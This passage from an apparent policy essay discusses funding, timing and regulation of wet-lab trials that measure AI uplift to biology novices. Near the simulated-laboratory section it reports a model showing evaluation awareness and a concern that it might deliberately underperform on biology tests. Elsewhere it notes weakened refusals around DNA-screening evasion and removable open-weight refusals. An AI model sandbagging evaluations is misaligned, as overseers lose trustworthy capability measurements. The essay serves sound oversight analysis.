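| Arrangement | Who would usually choose the evaluator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditee pays | The developer | It can start at once | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Joint industry fund | The fund's board, which may include developers | It splits the cost, and no single company is the client | Contributors can leave, and all of them prefer a null result |
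| Compulsory levy | A public or independent body | No developer can withhold its share | It needs a law, and companies will lobby over the rate and the board |
| Philanthropy | The donor | It doesn't depend on AI sales | A few donors can change their priorities |
| Government | A ministry or AI institute | It can pay for work that benefits everyone and handle secret results | Budgets and priorities change with ministers |
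| Insurers | The insurer | They lose money if they misjudge the risk | They count only the losses they cover |

Paskov and colleagues argue that public and philanthropic funders are uniquely placed to support work that no single organisation has a reason to pay for. Philanthropy is the quickest independent source of funding, and it has already paid for part of the largest trial. But donors can also be biased. A foundation that funds biosecurity because it fears AI-assisted attacks may find an alarming result easier to believe, and may prefer evaluators who share its fears. Funders, like developers, should therefore have no part in choosing the tasks, setting the pass rule or deciding whether to publish.

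Governments have the best reason to pay, since the public bears most of the risk. The UK AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. An 840-person trial would take roughly an eighth of that, so the institute could afford one but would have to drop other work. A government also has to justify the cost every year, which is difficult if earlier trials found nothing worrying.

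Brundage and colleagues call insurers natural clients for auditors, because insurers have strong financial reasons to estimate risk accurately. That makes sense for common losses such as data breaches, but less for biological attacks. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that would exhaust the policy. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year, so it wouldn't spend $10 million on a trial. The attack might do far more than $1 billion of damage, but the insurer wouldn't pay the rest. It could also exclude such attacks from the policy.

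Under a levy, the industry pays and a public body chooses the evaluator. Britain has a similar arrangement for gambling, where a compulsory levy on companies has funded research, prevention and treatment since April 2025. Before that, the companies decided how much to give and to whom. Brundage and colleagues list levies among the alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors that researchers should explore, but they don't recommend a particular model because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

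### The Active Site trial as a joint fund

The Active Site trial comes closest to a working example of pooled funding. Two philanthropic funders shared the cost with the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so no single developer was the evaluator's client. The arrangement also produced a large trial, which no developer had publicly done on its own.

But the trial did not assess any single developer's model on its own. When the Forum announced the study, it said participants would have "a leading multimodal AI model". In the trial, people in the AI arm could switch between models from three developers or use several at once. Hong and colleagues explain that these were the strongest models on relevant biology benchmarks.

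Someone planning an attack could also use several models, so a shared arm is the right way to test what novices can do with the best AI available. It also keeps all the AI users in one comparison, which matters when there are only 77 of them. The published accounts don't suggest that developers asked for a shared arm to protect themselves.

The shared AI arm protected the three companies anyway. Safety thresholds apply to a particular company's model, and a trial with a shared arm can't show whether any one model has crossed its threshold. After a null result, all three companies can cite the trial. If the AI arm had done three times as well as the controls, each company could have said that participants had relied on another company's model. Hong and colleagues published how much people used each model, but participants chose which models to use, so heavy use of a model by successful participants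 wouldn't prove that it had helped them most.

A shared arm can also hide a dangerous model among harmless ones. Suppose one of three models triples the success rate from 6.6% to 19.8%, the other two have no effect, and participants divide themselves evenly among the three. The shared arm's success rate would be 11%. With about 77 people in each arm, a trial would detect that increase about one time in four, compared with about three times in four if all the AI users had used the dangerous model. The problem disappears if participants quickly recognise and switch to the most useful model, but many novices wouldn't know which one that was.

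The trial blocked every other company's models, including xAI's Grok. Choosing the three best performers was reasonable, but a joint fund that tested only its members' models would give other developers a reason not to join. A fund should be able to test any frontier model, whether or not its developer contributes.

### A levy for two trials a year

METR suggests a trial every six months. The budget below shows what two a year might cost, under these assumptions:

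- The pass rule sets a limit of five percentage points on uplift, and 6.6% of controls succeed, so each arm needs 420 people.
- Each participant costs $12,500, which is Active Site's average rounded up, with no savings from scale.
- Back-checks add 10%. A reserve adds another 20%, to recruit more people if success rates turn out differently from expected.
- The fund employs ten people at $250,000 each, including overheads.

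| Item | One named model per trial | Three named models per trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in each trial | 840 | 1,680 |
| Cost of running one trial | $10.5m | $21.0m |
| Back-checks | $1.05m | $2.1m |
| Reserve | $2.1m | $4.2m |
| Total for two trials | $27.3m | $54.6m |
| The fund's own staff | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Annual budget | $29.8m | $57.1m |

The three-model trial costs less than three separate trials because the models share one control arm. It is large enough to test each model against the limit, but too small to rank the models reliably.

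If the developers covered by the levy had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a rate of 0.057% would fund the larger budget. A company with $50 billion of that revenue would pay about $29 million, roughly what it takes in every five hours. One with revenue of $200 million would pay about $114,000.

If the levy is based on revenue, a developer pays the same whether or not the fund tests its model that year, so it can't save money by avoiding a trial. A fee for each tested model would give developers a reason to object to having their models chosen. But a company that gives away its model's weights may have little revenue and pay almost nothing, even though its model could be the most important one to test. That is acceptable if the levy is meant to pay for trials rather than to charge companies for the risk they create.

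At first, recruitment would be a bigger constraint than money. The three-model version needs 3,360 participants a year, about 22 times as many as Active Site recruited. A new fund should start with one named model per trial, which costs no more than a shared arm of the same size and gives a clear result for one product. It could pick the model at random from the few that score highest on biology benchmarks, so that no developer could arrange to be left out. Any money left over could go towards training a second evaluation team.

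The law that creates the levy should also say who chooses the evaluator. Some possible rules are:

- A board of biosecurity specialists, statisticians and public officials makes the choice. Nobody who works for a developer or an evaluator, or owns shares in a developer, has a vote.
- The board publishes its requirements, and any team that meets them can join a list. If three or more qualify, it draws one by lot, giving teams with more capacity a better chance, as Gujarat did with its auditors.
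- The board chooses the evaluator before it draws the model, so a developer can't lobby for a friendly team.
- A developer can object to an evaluator only because of a specific conflict of interest, such as a lawsuit between them, and the board publishes the objection and its answer.
- The fee is the same whatever the trial finds. The fund holds back the last part until the evaluator has published the result.
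- The evaluator takes no other money from the model's developer during the trial or for a year afterwards, and discloses any earlier payments.

If only two teams qualify, they could take turns running the trials and doing the back-checks. They might go easy on each other because their roles would soon be reversed, so the board should send some samples to a university laboratory that runs no uplift trials. If only one team qualifies, the board should hire it on a contract for one or two trials, say publicly that there was no competition, and pay for people from elsewhere to work alongside it.

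## Keeping slow trials useful when models change every few weeks

Even a well-funded trial can end up describing models that most people have stopped using. The Active Site trial aged quickly:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Before June 2025 | The team designs and pilots the tasks, gets ethics approval and recruits 153 people |
| June 26, 2025 | First session, with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 |
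| August 7 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, which participants can use for the last 12 of the 39 sessions |
| August 18 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.1, which participants can use for the last five sessions |
| August 22 | Last session |
| February 18, 2026 | The paper comes out |

The whole project took more than a year. METR counted four frontier models released during the laboratory work, and participants got only two of them. The models from the first session were at least eight months old when the paper appeared.

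OpenAI alone published at least six system cards (safety reports on new or updated models) in 15 weeks of 2026:

- August 6: *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*
- September 3: *GPT-6 Astra System Card*
- October 7: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*
- October 26: *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, on GPT-6.1 Terra
- October 30: *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, on a biology model
- November 17: *GPT-6.2 System Card*

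The last four came out within 41 days, less time than Active Site's participants spent in the laboratory.

Outside testers keep up by working fast. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access 22 days before the release and delivered preliminary findings after four days. Earlier access gives testers more time, but often with an unfinished model. In its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) published observations it had made 47 days earlier, using an early snapshot.

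### What the 2025 trial still shows

The control arm's results have aged least. New models don't change how many novices could grow cells in 2025 with videos and textbooks, so the success rates of 55% for that task and 6.6% for all three core tasks are still useful baselines. They will slowly go out of date as chatbots write more of the web and more recruits have already learned some biology from AI.

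The AI arm's results imply that mid-2025 models added at most about seven successes per hundred novices. That limit doesn't apply to today's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, while o3, one of the models in the trial, had scored 44%, though refused questions may have been counted differently in the two scores. The later reanalysis of the transcripts also found that 2026 models avoid some of the mistakes that held participants back. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, or the effect of adding tools that automate laboratory work.

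The gap between test scores and laboratory results may have persisted as newer models replaced older ones. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the lab. Researchers already have the manual skills that novices lack, so this is only indirect evidence about novices.

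### A trial every six months

The METR essay accepts that a trial for every release is infeasible. It proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first and more later, while developers keep running benchmarks at each release. The trials would show whether the benchmark scores are still any guide to what people can do in a laboratory.

With six months between trials, the evidence can still be more than six months old. The table assumes eight weeks of laboratory work and models that are new at the first session.

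| Delay after the last session | Age of the models when the result appears | Age just before the next result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months, as with Active Site | 8 months | 14 months |
| 90 days | 5 months | 11 months |
| Two weeks, for the success counts only | 2 months | 8 months |

Publishing the counts before the full paper would help more than anything else on this list. This is realistic if the team has registered its analysis code and agreed beforehand which facts nobody may withhold.

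To calibrate a benchmark, the organisers would name it in advance and score every tested model on it with the same prompts and tools. After each trial, they would plot the measured uplift against the model's score. Once they had several points, they could fit a line and use it to predict a new model's uplift as soon as they had its score.

Suppose three trials, each with 420 people per arm, tested models that scored 50, 60 and 70 on a benchmark. The measured uplift was two, four and nine percentage points, each with a standard error of about two points. The best-fitting line rises by 0.35 percentage points of uplift for every point on the benchmark.

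| New model's score | Predicted uplift | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 6.8 points | 4 to 9 |
| 75 | 10.3 points | 6 to 15 |
| 80 | 12 points | 6 to 18 |

The prediction is most precise for a score between those already tested, but a new frontier model will usually score above them. These intervals are also optimistic, because they are valid only if the relationship is a straight line and sampling error is the only reason points stray from it. If the organisers had to estimate the scatter from the three points, the interval for a score of 80 would run from −12 to 36, which is too wide to be useful.

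There is one public data point so far, from a trial that mixed models from three developers. A series of trials that began next year would take more than two years to produce five more, and by then the benchmark might no longer be informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that the publicly described biology benchmarks all saturated rapidly, including those built to capture practical lab skills. Developers should keep every tested model available so that organisers can score the old models on a new benchmark without repeating the trials.

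New benchmarks keep replacing older ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that require a model to interpret raw data from routine experiments. Interpreting such data sounds closer to what novices need than answering exam questions, but only a calibration could show whether the new benchmark predicts novices' success any better.

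The choice of benchmark matters because scores don't all rise or fall together. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test, but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. A developer that could choose the benchmark afterwards would pick the one that predicted the least uplift.

Models' scores rise from year to year, but so do users' skill with AI and the quality of the tools around it. If uplift also rises, three or four trials can't show which of these caused it. One remedy is to give some participants in each trial an older model and compare them with participants using a new one at the same time, which helps separate the effect of the model from the effects of skill and tools.

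METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how this works in software. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was only a pilot, but the design would suit a laboratory and avoids asking people to work without AI, which some now refuse to do. However, it measures only the gain from one model generation to the next, so some trials still need a control arm without AI.

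### A trial that never stops

A footnote in the METR essay suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. Organisers would keep recruiting, and each new group would use whatever models were current. Medical researchers run some trials in a similar way, adding and dropping treatments as they go.

A continuous trial that enrolled 840 people a year would start about 16 each week, eight in each arm. If a model stayed the best available for six weeks, 48 people would begin with it. With 48 controls from the same weeks, the trial would detect a tripling of the success rate from 6.6% only about half the time. Results would also take at least 14 weeks, because the last recruits would need eight weeks in the laboratory.

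A six-month running average would be more precise, but it could hide the effect of a single dangerous model. So a continuous trial is better for tracking a trend than for deciding whether a particular release is safe. It can still give early warning if uplift is very large, and its team would not disperse between grants.

Each participant should use the same version of the model throughout, unlike in the Active Site trial, where the AI arm's tools changed twice. Developers would have to keep old versions running until the participants using them finish. Organisers should also compare AI users only with controls who started at about the same time, since recruits, supervisors and the internet all change over time. Because organisers would be checking results constantly, they would need a statistical method that allows for repeated checks, such as the e-process that Chugg and colleagues propose.

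### When a late answer is good enough

A twice-yearly series of trials lets developers release models first and learn about uplift later. According to the METR essay, this assumes that a release can be reversed to a meaningful degree. If a model runs only on the developer's servers and a later trial finds more uplift than expected, the developer can tighten the filters. A few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely.

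Developers can certainly change safeguards quickly. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external biology filters off, refused only 2% of requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. It told OpenAI on October 30. A week later, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. (Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.)

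But tightening safeguards doesn't take back advice that people have already received, so the delay is acceptable only if few people are likely to use the model for harm before the result arrives, or if the harm they could do is limited.

If a model adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, it adds ten expected deaths a year. A model that just missed a trial might wait 11 months for a result if the organisers took 90 days to publish, which would mean about nine expected deaths over the wait. If the added chance were 1 in 1,000, there would be about 900. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, and when the possible harm is that large, this uncertainty is a reason not to rely on a late result. The case for not relying on one is clearest for a model that might help experts make something new.

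The assumption fails completely for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't restore a filter, withdraw the model or stop anyone from training away its refusals. So the trial has to come before the release, and participants should use the model without its refusals and with the tools that others are likely to add.

Not every open-weight model needs a new eight-week trial before release. If a trial has already cleared a more capable closed model with its safeguards off, the result is good evidence about a weaker open one. This works only if trials of closed models finish before open-weight developers match those models, and only for open models without a special strength in biology.

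### Safeguards before results

Filters for biological and chemical requests take months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial's result before building them adds those months to the trial's delay. If a developer releases a model on the day of the first session, learns of the uplift five months later and then takes six months to build filters, the model lacks adequate protection for 11 months. A developer with filters already built could switch them on in the week the result arrived.

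The METR essay separates deciding when to start developing a safeguard from deciding when it has to work reliably. A forecast or a rising benchmark score is enough to justify starting, because a mistake would only waste some engineering work. Requiring the safeguard to work reliably affects customers, so developers should state beforehand which trial results would make it compulsory.

Developers may worry, with reason, that a safeguard will protect against the wrong danger or annoy biologists needlessly. They can reduce both risks by first trying it on a small share of traffic, or letting it flag requests without blocking them, and fixing its mistakes before anyone depends on it.

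Safeguard tests also fit the release schedule much better than tests of people do. SecureBio found the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals within four days. It is therefore sensible to require a test of each model's safeguards before release, and to use the slower trials to decide how strong those safeguards need to be.

### Replaying old conversations

The cheapest way to update a trial is to give its participants' questions to a newer model. Active Site's 77 AI users each sent an average of 23 prompts a day over about 37 sessions, or roughly 65,000 prompts in total. A model could answer them all quickly, but specialists could grade only a sample. Rodriguez and colleagues chose a planning step partly because its outcome was easy to verify from the notebooks, and it would make sense to start with other steps that have a known right answer.

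Replaying questions from an earlier trial to newer models can show whether they still give a particular piece of bad advice, without running a new trial. It also preserves novices' vague, confused prompts, which benchmarks usually lack.

Replaying a recorded conversation with a newer model works properly only for the next reply. If the old model named the wrong material and the new one asks for a photograph, nobody knows what the participant would have said, so the rest of the recording no longer fits. Researchers could have another model play the novice, but it might be more articulate or patient than a tired student. A replay also can't show whether a person would have believed the better advice or carried it out without spilling the sample.

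A study like the one by Zhang and colleagues includes human participants but no laboratory work. For the longest coding tasks, they recruited 47 science and engineering students and graduates who could program, and each typically did one task. A team could repeat that in weeks, whereas Active Site offered each participant 156 hours in the laboratory. Such a study can show whether novices get more out of new models, but not how much of that gain would remain when they work with real cells.

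### A laboratory in software

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 describes another substitute, built by Sequitur Research. Turner (2026) quotes the main details in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In a simulation, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its results. The work would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance once it had started.

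This measures something very different from novice uplift, because the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility and involved no human. A good result might mean that someone with access to an automated laboratory needs less skill than before, but it would be little evidence of what a beginner could do with basic equipment and no proper laboratory.

A simulation also contains only the problems its designers thought of, while a physical trial can run into contaminated hoods, mislabelled tubes and cells that die for no obvious reason, without anyone planning for them. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had shown, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that it might deliberately underperform on biology tests. A model can easily recognise a simulated laboratory as a test, so a poor result there is hard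 to trust.

OpenAI writes in the card that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for worrying uplift in this exercise. That is fair for a first attempt, which OpenAI calls exploratory. But until OpenAI sets a threshold, no score can change a release decision, and a developer can describe any score as informative.

An automated laboratory could repeat a sample of harmless simulated runs to measure how often success in software means success at the bench. The simulation could then replace some physical tests of automated work, but measuring uplift in novices would still require people in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* describes an automated laboratory, run with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which the model proposed experiments, learned from the results and cut the cost of producing protein by 40%. OpenAI's earlier *Measuring AI’s capability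 to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that the model's ideas made one standard procedure 79 times more efficient. Neither project measured uplift in novices.

### An expiry date for findings

Brundage and colleagues say an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. A trial report could set out its assumptions and this expiry rule on its first page. It should also name the exact model versions tested, because a product name isn't enough to identify them. In August 2026, OpenAI had July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at the same time, in different products.

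A trial's results should expire at different rates. The control arm's results might remain valid for two or three years. A reassuring result about AI should expire much sooner, because later models will probably be more helpful. A finding of dangerous uplift should stand until a new trial overturns it, because otherwise a developer could dismiss every bad result as being about an older model.

A reassuring result has to count until the next one is published. With a trial every six months and publication 90 days after the last session, each result would have to count for nine months from that session. If the organisers published the counts within two weeks, six and a half months would be enough. The shorter period is safer because AI would improve less before the next result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the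 length of task AI can complete, mostly in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow 3.5-fold in six and a half months and 5.7-fold in nine. AI's capabilities in biology may be improving more slowly, but nobody has run the trials that would show this.

Some events should end the period early:

- **A capability jump.** A new model scores more than a set margin above every tested model on the named benchmarks. With a margin of ten points on the virology test, the step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra would not have ended a finding, but the step from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would.
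- **New tools.** Developers or others connect the models to laboratory robots or specialised biology software that the participants didn't have. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warns that such combinations may have capabilities that aren't apparent when testers examine each part alone.
- **A corrected mistake.** A replay shows that new models have stopped giving the bad advice that explained much of the earlier failure.
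- **A change in access.** Someone publishes or steals the weights of a model that the developer had planned to control through its own servers.

The organisers should register the margins and benchmarks before the trial. A public registry, rather than the developer, should mark each finding as current or expired, since the developer may have relaxed its filters because of the result. When the finding expires, the developer should restore the stricter filters until there is new evidence.

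This makes reassurance expensive and short-lived, and developers will complain about it. But the expense falls mainly on those that want to run lighter safeguards. A developer that keeps its protections in place loses nothing when an old trial goes out of date.

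## Rules that make developers take part and act on results

An expiry date or a strict pass rule binds only developers that have agreed to take part in trials. No law in force in December 2026 appears to require a physical-world uplift trial, and several of the arrangements that might lead to one are voluntary.

### Who stays out of voluntary schemes

A developer has reason to join a voluntary scheme if it expects the gain in reputation to outweigh the drawbacks. The drawbacks are greatest for a company that has weak safeguards or suspects its model would do badly. Such a company can stay out, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that only wants to avoid the paperwork.

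The White House secured six signatures for its AI safety accord in September 2026. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not signing these agreements doesn't show that the companies' models are dangerous.

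Some biologists worry more about smaller developers. Researchers at six universities have warned that developers often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). None of the accord's six signatories specialises in such models.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argues that only legislation can extend it to every company. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations similarly call for compulsory, independent audits in a letter to the Senate.

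### What the rules require today

| Instrument | Does it reach physical trials? | Who picks the evaluator? | What must the developer disclose? | What follows a bad result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Only if a company or its auditor chooses to run one | The developer | The auditor's findings, to its own board | The company fixes the problem; there is no penalty |
| US pre-release access | The access period is too short for one | The government | The model itself, to the government | No public rule says |
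| EU Code and AI Act | The Code lists uplift studies as one option | The developer, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | A detailed report to the Commission, and sometimes a public summary | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model and impose fines |
| California's law | No | The developer, if it uses one | Its safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments, to the public | The developer must follow its own framework |
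| New York's law, from January 2027 | No | The developer, if it uses one | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with higher fines for repeat violations |

The White House accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. It lists biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks to monitor, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump told reporters AI firms should police themselves.

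The companies have since agreed that by December 31 each is to hire an external auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company must therefore hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

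The accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does allow this variation.

For uplift trials, what the auditor checks is a bigger problem than who the auditor is. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, which doesn't require finding out how much the model helps a novice. A biology filter can work as intended and still be too weak or too strict for the danger, and an uplift trial is one of the few ways to find out.

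**Pre-release access for the US government.** A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes the order's statement that this is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Thirty days of access before release is enough for benchmarks and expert questioning, but not for a trial like Active Site's. That trial ran 39 sessions over 58 days, so 30 days would have allowed about 20, and participants did not get the RNA task until session 23. A trial could still start during the access period and continue after release. If it began on the first day and the organisers published the success counts two weeks after the last session, the result would arrive about 40 days after release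 instead of 70.

The EU's Code of Practice describes how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, notes that the Code says these developers should give external evaluators free access to their models, although the Act doesn't explicitly call for audits of a company's own evaluations. The Code lists human uplift studies as an acceptable evaluation method, but developers can use others.

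Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test each model for serious risks, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the Code's full risk assessment. Broadly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must foresee no new kind of danger and know of no other difference that would raise the risk.

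This exemption is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, and most new frontier models would not qualify because they score higher than their predecessors. But the comparison relies heavily on benchmarks. If nobody has tested the older model in a laboratory, the exemption extends an untested assumption to the newer one.

The second exception applies if a developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Only one team has publicly run a large wet-lab trial, so a developer could often make that claim about laboratory work.

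Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In principle, it could commission a wet-lab trial against the developer's wishes. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, enough to pay for about 140 trials with 840 participants each.

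California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

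The amended version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Neither state requires a trial, but California's law makes a developer's promises enforceable. If a company promised in its framework to run a registered trial before relaxing its biology filters, ignoring that promise would break the law. The company could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Putting a trial commitment in a framework may be the quickest way to make it legally binding in the United States.

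### The three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test | Control over release | Support so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seems unacceptably dangerous | A discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |
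| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Introduced by Senator Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Led by Representative Trahan; the Republican who led the original has not formally joined |

Any of them could lead to laboratory trials if the new regulator wanted them. The SAFE AI Act would solve the access problem most directly, since its evaluators would test models before companies used them even internally. But evaluators based in a company's offices can't run a wet-lab trial there, so they would need the authority and money to commission one elsewhere.

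The other two proposals would depend heavily on who chooses the verification organisation. If developers could choose any accredited body, the system would resemble Gujarat's audit system before its reform, where plants chose and paid certified auditors whose reports were often false. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, but a rule that assigned evaluators by lot would be stronger.

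The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, set duties according to a developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and published information about each model (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Whichever bill advances should also require publication of the number of people who succeeded in each arm of a trial. Otherwise a model could be approved on the basis of a trial that nobody outside the government could assess.

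None of the current proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could still require its own trials. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold over those 18 months.

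### Three ways to attach consequences

The law could make a developer wait for a trial's result before releasing a model, let it release the model but require a test by a deadline, or hold it liable for harm on terms that reward testing. The table assumes that a trial starts when the model is ready and lasts eight weeks, and that its success counts are available two weeks after it ends.

| | Approval before release | Release with a deadline | Liability and insurance |
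| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay to release | 10 weeks | None | None |
| Public use before a result | None | 10 weeks | Possibly indefinite |
| If nobody runs the trial | The model stays unreleased | Stricter safeguards return | Nothing happens until someone sues or an insurer objects |
| Suitable for open weights | Yes | No | Rarely |

**Approval before release** gives the public the most protection, but it is slow. If a new model brings in 5% of a company's $50 billion annual revenue, a ten-week delay costs the company about $480 million in revenue, nearly 50 times the price of a $10 million trial. Trial teams would also become a bottleneck, because developers release new models so often.

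Requiring prior approval makes more sense for actions that are hard to reverse or that rely on a claim of low risk. A developer should need a satisfactory trial result before it publishes the weights of a model that scores at expert level, or before it switches off protections on the grounds that users couldn't do the physical work.

**Release with a deadline** suits a model that stays on the developer's servers with strong safeguards running. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement called accelerated approval, under which it can let a company sell a drug based on early evidence, provided the company runs a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

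The system has sometimes been slow to remove drugs that fail. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023, partly because its manufacturer contested the withdrawal. By then, Congress had given the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

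An uplift rule should use that power from the start. The developer would have to finish recruiting before it released the model, hold the first session by release day and let the evaluator publish the counts within ten weeks. If it missed the deadline or failed the trial, stricter safeguards would apply automatically. The developer could appeal, but the safeguards would stay in place during the appeal.

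**Liability** doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which models to test. It gives a developer a reason to investigate any danger it might have to pay for. But a biological attack could do far more damage than any company can pay for.

Suppose a trial would lead a developer to improve its safeguards, halving an annual 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The improvement would save the public an average of $50 million a year. If the developer would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, the improvement would save it only $2.5 million a year. A $10 million trial would be worth running for the public, but the developer would not recover its cost in the first year.

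The law could strengthen the incentive by letting courts presume that a company was negligent if it released an expert-level model without a current trial, and leaving the company to prove otherwise. Damages could be capped for a company that had used an independently chosen evaluator and acted on the result. The second condition is necessary because otherwise a company could run a trial, ignore an alarming finding and still claim protection.

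The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers unintended actions that models take against third parties, such as an AI agent hacking a hospital. It fits less well when a person uses a model's laboratory advice to hurt people, so a rule meant to encourage uplift trials should cover misuse explicitly.

Insurers and investors could act sooner than courts. Kahn reports that Brundage thinks insurers may demand audits before they cover AI developers or their customers, and that shareholders could sue a listed company that failed to check its models. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require AI suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. But insurers consider only the losses their policies cover, so a government that wanted laboratory trials would do better to make a current trial result a condition of its own contracts.

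### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Drug approval shows that a company can pay for and organise its own trials without controlling the outcome. A company can ask the FDA to agree the design of a major trial in advance. The FDA also inspects trial sites, receives data on individual patients and redoes important analyses. The company has to produce the evidence because it usually can't sell its drug otherwise.

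An AI regulator could copy most of this. It could approve a trial's tasks, size and pass rule before recruitment, send inspectors to the laboratory and require the raw data. These powers would make it safer to let a developer pay for a trial directly, though choosing the evaluator at random would still help.

The comparison becomes less useful in several places:

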